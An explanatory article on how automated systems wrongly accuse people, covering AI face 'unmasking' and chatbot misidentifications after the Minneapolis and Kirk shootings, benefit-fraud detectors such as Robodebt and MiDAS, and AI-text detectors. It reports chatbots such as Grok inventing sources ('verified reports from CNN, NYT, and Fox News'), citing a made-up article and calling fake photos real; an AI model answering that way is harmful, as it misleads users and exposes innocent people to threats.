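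Some results seem to contradict this. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancing degraded photos raised the accuracy of face recognition by 55.4 percentage points, probably because a poor photo can still contain identifying details that an algorithm trained on sharp photos can't use until the photo is enhanced. But *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that restoration helps only under some conditions, and warns that a picture that looks better to people may not work better for identification. With a single photo of an unknown suspect, nobody can tell whether the details that enhancement adds are right.

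### From a generated face to two real men

On 7 January 2026 a masked agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Bystanders' videos spread within hours, and users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the agent's mask. Grok produced realistic images of an unmasked man. According to RTÉ's *AI deepfakes of Minnesota shooter and victim appear online*, the head of an anti-Trump political committee posted such images with the words "We need his name", and the post got more than 1.3 million views. He later claimed he had deleted it after learning the images were AI-generated.

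The name "Steve Grove" began to circulate the same day. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) says its origin was not immediately clear. Hillis (2026) reports in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* that the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta thinks people probably ran a generated face through a reverse image search, which returned the name. Tuquero (2026) observes in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* that a Missouri gun shop owner called Steven Grove resembles the man in the pictures, which would fit DiResta's explanation.

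If DiResta is right, the search had almost no chance of success. A police search can find the culprit if his photo is in the database, but a search with an invented face returns whoever looks most like that face, which will almost never be the right person, however good the algorithm is.

The publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main newspaper in Minneapolis, is also called Steve Grove. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) suggests the rumour may have started with him instead. Either way, once posts included a name, people could find a target without comparing faces.

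Lead Stories' *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (2026) describes a Facebook post from the day of the shooting that told readers to contact the local prosecutor and demand charges against Steve Grove. The gun shop owner woke the next morning to many accusations, and he and his family received threats. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota, but Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. Thousands of posts targeted the publisher, including one that urged people to find his address. People also accused his newspaper of covering up the truth. The newspaper denied any connection with the agent in a statement, but people still called for a boycott.

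Reporters identified the agent as Jonathan Ross without seeing his face. Officials had mentioned that a car had dragged him during an earlier stop, and a court filing about a matching incident gave his name.

Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame of the video. The sharpened image shows an agent with no head or hands and a leg that merges into a gun on the ground, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). Lead Stories (2026) found that some viewers thought the image showed a gun in Pretti's hand before he was shot. AI enhancement can therefore mislead people about what someone did, even when they know who he is.

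### A sheriff's "much clearer image"

AI-enhanced photos can fool public officials too. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released photos of a suspect in sunglasses, and people asked Grok to improve them. One result looked like Nicolás Maduro, who was then Venezuela's president. PolitiFact reports that a Utah sheriff's office shared another, which carried Grok's watermark, as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The office later edited its post to say that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

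An AI-enhanced picture can also make a correct identification look wrong. CBS News reports that one showed a man much older than the 22-year-old whom police arrested. Some people were confused when his police photo looked nothing like the versions they had seen, according to Gizmodo. After a later shooting at Brown University, officials warned the public that enhanced versions of the pictures they were releasing could lead to more misidentifications, according to the news agency AFP.

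### How a chatbot works out who is in a picture

A reverse image search turns a picture into a digital fingerprint based on its colours, shapes and textures, then looks for copies of the picture. Most chatbots that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested in 2025 seemed instead to describe the picture in words, search the web for those words, and refine the search with what they found, according to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025).

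Chatbots can misidentify a photo because the same description fits many pictures. One of OpenAI's models mistook a photo of earthquake damage in Morocco for one of shelling in Ukraine because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling. Grok said a photo of a flood in Valencia was taken in Venice because someone in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt. Once a chatbot got the place wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

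Chatbots can also mistake a person for someone similar or more familiar. Most of the chatbots mistook Pope Leo XIV for one of his predecessors, usually Francis. CJR suggests this may be because there are far more photos of the earlier popes, which would be the same bias towards common faces that affects upsampling. There may be no photos of a private person for a chatbot to learn from. A description such as "a man in his forties with a beard" is useless as a search query, so the chatbot probably takes most of its answer from the caption or the user's question.

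Getting a picture's location wrong can amount to an accusation, because it places the people shown at an event they didn't attend. In tests by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described a Catholic procession in Poland as a protest held in Southampton after a man's death.

### Rumours that come back as answers

Shootings are especially risky because people want a name before reliable sources have one. After Kirk's death, CBS News found ten posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect. One person it wrongly named was Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto at the time. His name and photo came from an account impersonating a Fox television station in Nevada, according to Futurism.

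When users asked Grok whether the rumour was true, it replied that Mallinson was the alleged suspect "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", and that a photo appeared to show him at the scene. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) notes that none of those outlets had reported this. Grok's reply made an anonymous rumour seem to have three well-known sources. Grok later said it had named the wrong person, but the posts had already spread.

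Google's AI Overview made a different mistake, identifying Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, as the man the FBI was looking for. Kozak's name must have appeared in many reports of the shooting, so this looks like the same confusion of roles that affected James Keene. The false text was gone by the next morning.

Grok also misidentified Ahmed al Ahmed, the shopkeeper who disarmed a gunman during the attack on a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. It called him Edward Crabtree and cited a made-up article, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, traced the name to a website created on the day of the attack. AFP reports that Grok also mistook a picture of al Ahmed for one of an Israeli hostage and claimed that one of the victims had staged his injuries.

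### Tests of image verification

The Tow Center gave seven chatbot models ten news photos and asked where and when each was taken and by whom. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5%) got all three right. OpenAI's GPT-5, the newest model tested, did so just over a quarter of the time. If each model gave 40 answers, about 11 of the 14 came from GPT-5. The Columbia Journalism Review says GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search, which may explain its lead.

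All ten photos were authentic, but every model labeled at least one as AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high mislabeled six. Such errors can also harm people, for example when someone who films an assault is accused of faking it.

Naming the photographer is a hard test, and the models tested are now old. Full Fact's trial began in February 2026 and covered three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Reporters asked the models about claims they were about to fact-check, and found 39 major errors in five months. They don't say how many questions they asked, so the error rate is unknown. The models can still be compared roughly if they all got the same questions. Of the 33 errors found before Full Fact published its articles, 23 involved Grok, nine ChatGPT, and 21 at least one Gemini model.

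Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. Both objections are reasonable, and ordinary users may well get better answers. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, and by then published fact checks could have helped Gemini answer correctly.

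Chatbots still gave different results in September 2026. Grok repeatedly called an altered photo from a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot replied that it lacked the evidence to decide, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

Relying on a chatbot to check whether an unmasked face is real is also risky. Gizmodo showed Gemini one of the fake pictures of the Minneapolis agent and got the answer that it was "likely a real photograph". Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in images made with Google's own tools, but this picture wasn't made with them. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a picture is real.

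### What a ban on naming people would miss

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, removed its bot from X after the bot described Kirk's shooting as hypothetical. Google told NewsGuard that one false AI Overview about Kirk violated its policies. xAI answered questions about the Minneapolis images with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies".

Stopping chatbots from naming private people based on their faces would prevent guesses from resemblance, but it wouldn't have prevented the worst cases here. In Minneapolis, Grok supplied a face, and the name seems to have come from elsewhere. In Mallinson's case, the name came from a rumour, and users only asked whether the rumour was true.

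Those cases need other rules. An image tool could refuse to fill in the hidden part of a real person's face when the user wants to identify them. Users would lose little, since the result is useless for identification, but the tool would have to distinguish such requests from harmless ones, such as repairing a torn family photo. A chatbot could also decline to confirm that someone is a suspect unless it has fetched a police statement or news report that names them. Comparing Grok's answer with the outlets it cited would have exposed the error about Mallinson.

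### When a wrong answer becomes a source

A chatbot's false answer can keep circulating after the conversation ends if someone posts it. After Kirk's death, pro-Kremlin sources claimed that he had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies and cited a Google AI summary as proof. NewsGuard searched the list and did not find him.

A posted answer is also a new web page, which another chatbot may fetch when someone asks the same question. Ten posts that repeat one answer can look like ten sources, although they contain no more evidence than the first. It is hard to prove that a chatbot has repeated a particular error from such a post, because chatbots don't reliably show where their answers come from. But they do use false articles as sources. Grok relied on the invented article about Crabtree, and in Full Fact's trial a Gemini model cited fake news articles to support a false claim about King Charles.

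The same process can spread corrections. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing its articles, several chatbots gave the right answer and cited the fact check. This helps only after someone has written a fact check, and even then it doesn't always work. Two Gemini models still described a fake image of the Earth as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then claimed he wasn't the mayor.

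## How fraud detectors accuse honest claimants and customers

Fraud detectors usually have the right person, but they can be wrong about what that person did, or whether they meant to do it.

### Three designs

A rule-based detector flags any claim that meets a condition set in advance. Data matching compares two registers, such as benefit claims and tax records, and flags people whose entries disagree. A risk score comes from a model that has learned from past cases which features tend to go with fraud or error. Real systems often combine these designs.

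Suppose a cleaner called Nadia loses her job in February and claims unemployment benefit. Her former employer reports that she quit. If a fixed rule gives priority to the employer's version, the office treats Nadia as never having been entitled to benefit and sends her a bill. Data matching may go wrong because a payroll record gives her earnings from January to March as a single total. The total looks like evidence of hidden work when it is compared with her statement that she earned nothing in March, and the office may stop her payments until she explains it.

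A risk score can flag a claim that contains no discrepancy. If many past claims from people of Nadia's age in her type of housing turned out to be wrong, her claim goes near the top of a list, and an official writes to ask for her bank statements. If she sends them, the matter probably ends there, but if the letter goes to an old address, she may lose her benefit for not replying.

A faulty rule produces the same error for everyone it applies to. It can harm thousands of people within months, but checking a few cases should be enough to expose it. Errors in a risk score are harder to notice because there is no single faulty step to find.

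Banks also apply fixed rules to their customers. A reader's comment under Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a family building a house in Costa Rica who sent repeated transfers of $7,000 to $9,500 for materials and wages. According to the comment, their American investment company blocked the account because the transfers looked like a large sum split up to escape notice, and it wasn't interested in their receipts. One unverified comment can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible because payments to a builder can look the same as a money launderer's instalments in a list of transfers.

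### Robodebt's averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme matched benefit claims with tax records using fixed rules rather than a model trained on past cases. According to EPIC's *The Shakedown State* (2022), it divided a person's annual earnings by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate was higher than what the person had reported, the scheme counted the difference as undeclared income.

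A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefit for the other half. The formula spreads the yearly total of A$26,000 evenly, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. The person truthfully reported earning nothing during the 13 fortnights on benefit, but the calculation shows A$13,000 of undeclared income, even though both registers are accurate. The method works only for people whose pay is steady all year, and they are the least likely to need unemployment benefit.

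Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that over 526,000 people received such debt notices between 2016 and 2020. EPIC's figure is nearly a million, which may include initial letters that never led to debts. Staff had previously checked discrepancies, but the new scheme sent notices without human review, and people had to repay the money or prove they didn't owe it. The government ended the scheme in November 2019 after a court challenge and later agreed to refund more than 380,000 people. Gilman also reports at least three suicides.

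A royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It found that welfare fraud, which ministers had talked about for years, occurred in less than 0.1% of cases.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan used similar averages, but it also accused people of fraud. In October 2013 its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old computer system. According to Gilman, the agency laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators.

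In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with what claimants had reported. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, usually through an online account. The claimant had 10 days to reply, or 14 by post. If no reply came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

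MiDAS then sent notices. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment. Next it intercepted tax refunds. If these didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Data matching found the discrepancies. Fixed if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees, then turned them into findings of fraud. The agency wrote these rules, and a contractor, FAST, coded them. The court describes no step that learned from past cases. MiDAS could not judge a claimant's intentions, although fraud depends on them.

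Some of the discrepancies were not real. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided this by the 13 weeks of the quarter and claimed that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he was out of work. Other errors arose when the agency moved records from the old computer system. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that MiDAS even accused people who had never received unemployment benefits.

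Carmelita Colvin's case involved a different rule. When a worker and an employer disagreed about how a job had ended, the system automatically took the employer's side, according to a lawyer who helped hundreds of accused claimants and spoke to Undark. Colvin's employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit, while Colvin understood that it had suspended her and then let her go. The agency demanded over $13,000 from her. The employer finally testified in late 2019 and admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

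Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched records going back six years, and people who had stopped claiming had little reason to check their accounts. The consulting firm CSG had recommended that an examiner review each proposed decision and that the form make clear that people had to answer it. The agency did neither, and its new form dropped the old one's warning that not answering would lead to a finding of fraud. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to offer claimants fewer answers that would clear them.

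The agency charged penalties of up to four times the overpayment. It billed Patti Jo Cahoo for $7,095 in benefits plus the maximum penalty of $28,380. An examiner opened her case by hand, so it was not fully automatic, and she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails after she stopped claiming. Charette reports that the agency's income from recovered money and fines rose from around $3 million to over $69 million in little more than a year.

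### What the 85% and 44% measure

The state later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results. The last row of the table uses the total of 43,928 reversals from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017).

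| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Many accounts, including Gilman's, instead give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier, partial review of about 22,000 automated findings. If those findings are among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

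In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS alone therefore had a precision of about 15% in detecting fraud, but a much higher precision in detecting overpayments. That doesn't excuse the accusations, since the penalty was for fraud, and someone who makes an honest mistake on a form should only have to return the extra money.

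The two groups of cases in the table may have differed from the start, so investigators did not necessarily halve the error rate. The court also found that staff could make fraud findings using the same logic trees as the computer, in which case their involvement added little.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Three months later, the US Department of Labor determined that those findings had broken federal rules.

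### What Michigan paid

In 2017 Michigan passed a law against basing fraud findings only on discrepancies found by a computer, and began refunding $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval on 30 January 2024 of a $20 million settlement in the main class action.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people covered by the settlement at about 3,000. The $20 million would average less than $7,000 each, before any legal fees. The group was small because the settlement covered only people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves (*Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, Michigan Public, 2023).

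Two contractors settled another case for a total of $180,000. Claims against two agency supervisors failed when Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, ruled that the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law. A further settlement, for $55 million, was awaiting approval in April 2025. Gilman notes an ongoing lawsuit alleging that the agency still freezes benefits improperly.

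Refunds can't undo all of the damage. In 2017 a county sheriff's office turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge and her debt to the state, nearly three years before a judge dismissed the charge. Thousands of people may have gone bankrupt, but the number is very uncertain, as Gilman gives it as more than 1,000 in one place and over 11,000 in another.

### Learning from the wrong cases

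A model that learns from past cases can avoid crude rules like Michigan's, but it depends on what investigators recorded, including what they counted as fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) counts a wrong claim as fraud in its statistics if the claimant could reasonably be expected to know that the facts affected their benefit, and if the payment stops or falls after a review. This definition, from DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2023* (2023), doesn't require evidence that the person meant to deceive anyone. A model trained on such labels would learn to flag some careless people as well as dishonest ones.

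Investigators only learn whether a claim is fraudulent if they examine it, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. In the invented example below, 5% of claims from each group, foreign nationals and citizens, are fraudulent. Investigators check four times as many claims from foreign nationals as from citizens, choosing at random within each group.

| | Foreign nationals | Citizens |
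| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 500 |
| Claims investigated | 2,000 | 500 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 25 |
| Frauds found, as a share of all claims | 1% | 0.25% |
| Honest people investigated | 1,900 | 475 |

If developers train a model on these records and treat every unchecked claim as honest, foreign nationals will appear four times as likely as citizens to commit fraud. The office may then use all 2,500 checks on foreign nationals. If it does, it will find about 125 frauds among them and none among citizens, which will seem to confirm the model's prediction.

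In this example, dividing the number of frauds found by the number of investigations gives the true rate of 5% in both groups, but only because the checks within each group were random. Real investigators follow tip-offs and hunches, so the claims they examine aren't typical of either group. The best remedy is to check some claims at random, whatever their score.

A model can still discriminate by nationality after nationality is removed from its inputs, because other inputs can serve as proxies. A postcode or a history of short tenancies can reveal a good deal about where people come from and how poor they are.

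### Housing benefit and the missing comparison

About two-thirds of the British housing benefit claims flagged as high risk between 2020 and 2023 were legitimate. The model behind those flags is fairly simple. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* explains that it uses standard regression equations to estimate how likely a claim is to end or shrink, and by how much. The expected saving is roughly:

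expected reduction = chance the claim ends × current benefit + chance it shrinks × expected decrease

DWP ranked all claims by risk each month and marked the top 400,000 for local councils to review. Like a face search without a threshold, this method always produces suspects, and it would mark 400,000 claims even if every claimant were honest.

The model predicts a fall in benefit, which can happen without fraud. People in supported accommodation, which is for people who need help to live independently, were two to three times as likely to have their benefit end, and they tended to receive more. This gave them high scores, and councils complained that such cases made up a large proportion of their lists. When a tenant legitimately moves out and stops claiming, that case still raises the scores of later tenants.

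The model also didn't account for recent reviews, so a person could stay near the top of the list even after a council had fully checked their claim. DWP let councils decide how to handle these cases.

The share of flagged claims that were actually wrong may be even lower than a third, because DWP allowed the council to count a review as successful if it ended the claim after the claimant didn't answer its questions. Some of those people had probably moved or no longer needed the benefit, but others may have been ill or unable to find the documents.

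Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) calls the algorithm underperforming because it did much worse in use than in its pilot. A comparison with random selection would be more useful. The algorithm flags about two honest people for every wrong claim it finds, so about a third of its flags are correct. If a third of all housing benefit claims are wrong, random selection would do just as well. If only 5% are wrong, the algorithm is more than six times as good as random selection.

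DWP checks a random sample of claims every year, and it estimated that 5.5% of housing benefit spending in 2022–23 was overpaid. That figure is a share of money, so it can't be compared directly with the model's results. The share of claims overpaid should be higher, because most wrong claims are only partly wrong. For Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, 12.8% of the money was overpaid but 24% of claims were. If the ratio were the same for housing benefit, about 10% of claims would be overpaid, and the model would be roughly three times as good as picking claims at random. This is a rough guess, but DWP should be able to replace it with a measured figure. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists housing benefit among the benefits that DWP measured again that year.

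A newer programme, Targeted Case Review, looks weaker by this standard. In 2024–25 it found errors in 20% of the Universal Credit claims it reviewed, below the 24% that DWP had expected, according to the National Audit Office. That rate is no better than in the random sample two years earlier, where 24% of claims were overpaid. The comparison isn't exact, because overpayments fell in the meantime and the random checks may be more thorough. The programme still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, so even barely targeted reviews can save the government money. That figure doesn't include the burden on honest claimants of finding and sending documents.

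### The case for risk scores

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) makes the department's best case for risk scoring. Advances are loans to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment, and DWP approved 1.4 million of them, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. The document argues that doing nothing would let criminals steal public money, while asking every applicant for full evidence would delay help for all of them. It says a machine-learning model lets officials concentrate on the riskiest requests.

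The safeguards are better than Michigan's. An employee decides every flagged request without seeing its score. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests, and the employee doesn't know which are which. This should reduce automation bias, and it gives DWP some labels that don't depend on which requests the model flags. Honest applicants whom the model flags typically wait one day longer, and people whose requests are refused can apply again.

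Flagged requests were about three times as likely to be fraudulent as the random ones, though DWP counts every refusal as a correct flag. This ratio alone doesn't show how often a flag falls on an honest applicant, which also depends on how many random requests officials refuse. If they refuse 2% of random requests, they refuse 6% of flagged ones, and 94% of the flags are wrong. If they refuse 20% of random requests, they refuse 60% of flagged ones, and 40% of the flags are wrong.

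DWP found that the model flagged some groups too often, and the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* identifies them as people aged 45 and over and foreign nationals. Flags on the older applicants were also less likely to be correct. Officials refused about the same share of flagged requests from foreign nationals as from British applicants, but a larger share of foreign applicants can still be honest people under suspicion, because more of them are flagged. If the model flagged 10% of foreign applicants and 5% of British ones, and a third of the flags were correct in both groups, about 6.7% of all foreign applicants would be honest people with a flag, compared with 3.3% of British ones.

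DWP nevertheless saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test. Too few flagged applicants had answered its questions about ethnicity and disability, so larger disparities could exist that nobody has measured.

In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. It added that its wider improvements had prevented much more fraud. The model's cost is not public, so it isn't clear whether the savings exceed it. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that DWP has four more models in development and testing.

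### When a flag stops the money

The same kind of flag can do far more harm than a one-day delay if the deployer stops payments before checking the claims. In December 2020, California's unemployment agency hired the company Pondera to review 10 million pandemic claims. Its software flagged 1.1 million as suspicious, and the agency stopped paying all of them without notice. EPIC reports that a state investigation later found that at least 600,000 of these claims were legitimate.

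The precision was therefore 45% at most. California did have a serious problem with criminal gangs using stolen identities to claim benefits. Gilman cites an official estimate that fraud took 11% to 15% of all American unemployment benefits during the pandemic. If California's share of fraudulent claims was similar, the software may have been three or four times as good as random selection, about as good as DWP's model for advances. But California cut off hundreds of thousands of unemployed people in the middle of a pandemic. It could have investigated first, or at least warned people and given them a few days to prove who they were, although that would have meant paying some criminals for longer.

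### The Dutch model and the Dutch rules

In the Netherlands, a discriminatory risk model and harsh repayment rules made each other worse. The state subsidized day care, covering up to 90% of the cost for poorer families. From 2013, the tax office used an automated system with some machine learning to flag claims for suspected fraud. Gilman writes that the system associated low income and ethnic minorities with a higher risk. It used dual nationality as a data point, and people of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely to come under suspicion.

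The repayment rules made it ruinous for parents to be flagged by the model. Until 2019 the tax office, with the support of the highest administrative court, held that parents who could not account for a small part of their costs could lose the entire allowance for the year. Most had already spent the money on day care, so they suddenly owed thousands of euros they did not have. They also had to prove their innocence without being able to find out what was missing from their files.

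As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations, and the authorities took more than 1,600 children into foster care. In 94% of cases, the government had no evidence of wrongful intent. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later. The state promised victims up to €30,000 each but paid slowly while their debts kept growing.

A model without ethnic bias would have spread the repayment demands more evenly among Dutch families, but it would not have reduced the amount of any demand.

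## How AI-text and plagiarism detectors accuse honest writers

When a university suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay, it often has little evidence besides the essay itself, so many universities use software that estimates whether a machine wrote it.

People easily confuse these AI-text detectors with plagiarism software, partly because the company Turnitin sells both. Plagiarism software compares an essay with web pages, publications and other students' work, and shows each matching passage with its source. It can also flag honest work, since correctly quoted sentences, reference lists and stock phrases appear in other texts too. But a reader can open the source and check whether the student copied the passage.

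An AI-text detector gives a score and sometimes highlights passages, but there is no source to compare the text against. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedic student whose essay Turnitin flagged as 84% AI-written. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

### Predictable words and learned patterns

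Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to each of the n words, based on the words before it. Suppose a letter begins "Thank you for your" and continues "help and advice". If the model gives those last three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. If the letter instead continues "help and marmalade", and the model gives "marmalade" a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 20.

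Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so some detectors flag text with low perplexity, meaning that its words are easy to predict. People write predictable sentences too, especially if they have a small vocabulary or have to follow a fixed format. James Zou, who co-wrote a study of detectors, told Education Week (2023) that pupils still learning English may use more common words and so be falsely flagged more often.

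Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers train a model on texts labelled as human or machine-written so that it learns to tell them apart. The model can learn any feature that separates the two groups, including some that have little to do with who wrote the text. If nearly all the human examples come from native speakers, for instance, the classifier may treat plain, careful English as a sign of AI. Developers can reduce such errors by finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and training it on them, a method known as hard-negative mining. The company Pangram credits this method for its low false positive rate, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

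### The 2023 study of English learners

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023), and about 5% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, so a lecturer who tried all seven would have found a flag for almost every student.

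The researchers then had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a native speaker's vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of these versions, about 12% on average, even though an AI had now worked on them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the average share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This increase is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because ChatGPT had partly written the simplified essays and some of the flags were arguably correct.

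The sample was small, and the two groups differed in age, country and type of exam as well as in first language, so language may not explain the whole gap. Turnitin objects that all the TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words, and that the study didn't include Turnitin's detector, which doesn't accept texts that short. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old language model. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) opposes the use of detectors but found too little evidence to be sure of a bias, although its authors would not have been surprised by one.

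In its own test, Turnitin found no statistically significant difference in false positive rates between native and non-native writers for texts of at least 300 words. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger, and the false positive rate was significantly above the company's 1% target. But most of the non-native texts came from short, school-level tasks, because Turnitin had no suitable collection of full-length university work, so the result is only modest evidence about a 3,000-word essay by a foreign master's student.

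Some detectors now wrongly flag non-native writers much less often. Pangram reports that its classifier flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays and 0.032% of about 25,000 texts by non-native writers. The 0.032% rate is still about three times its general rate of 0.01%, though the company does not consider the difference significant.

### Why newer tests disagree

Recent evaluations use far more text, but the detectors' performance in them ranges from excellent to useless. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) covers 13 detectors and more than 280,000 samples of student work, and concludes that current detectors are inadequate for high-stakes assessment. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors with RoBERTa, a free one, and found that Pangram made almost no errors. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial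 detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing company.

| Test | Texts | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Trusting AI to detect AI?* | Student coursework, theses and code | Acceptable on theses, systematic failures on short coursework and code |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 human passages from novels, news, blogs, reviews and CVs | False positive rate of 0% for Pangram, 0.1% for Originality.ai, 0.7% for GPTZero and 95% for RoBERTa |
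| Epoch AI | 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific papers | False positive rate of 0% for Pangram and GPTZero, 4% for Originality.ai |
| Park and colleagues | Academic documents from 2018–2022 by non-native writers | False positive rate from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detectors, but some comes from the texts, because a short text gives a detector less evidence. Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words for this reason. With thresholds tuned for each type of text, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and none of the CVs, which averaged almost 800.

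A writer's subject can affect the risk of a false accusation because some fields leave little freedom in wording. Two students who correctly describe the same titration will use many of the same words in the same order. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* finds a significant bias against science and engineering students, and attributes it to how formulaic technical writing is. Jabarian and Imas's collection contains no student essays, and half of it is excerpts from novels published before 2000, so their results are good evidence that Pangram works on ordinary published prose but weaker evidence that it works on first-year lab reports. Technical writing is not the hardest type for every detector, however. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the fiction but only 1% of the scientific passages.

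A badly chosen threshold can make any detector look useless. RoBERTa flagged 95% of human passages at a threshold of 0.5, and 90% even at 0.9. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the threshold for Amazon reviews, its false positive rate fell to 31%, but it then missed between a quarter and a half of the AI-written reviews. Park and colleagues used every detector with its standard settings, and four simple methods based on word probabilities flagged nearly every document. If a detector flags everything, researchers need to try a different threshold before they can judge whether its scores contain useful information.

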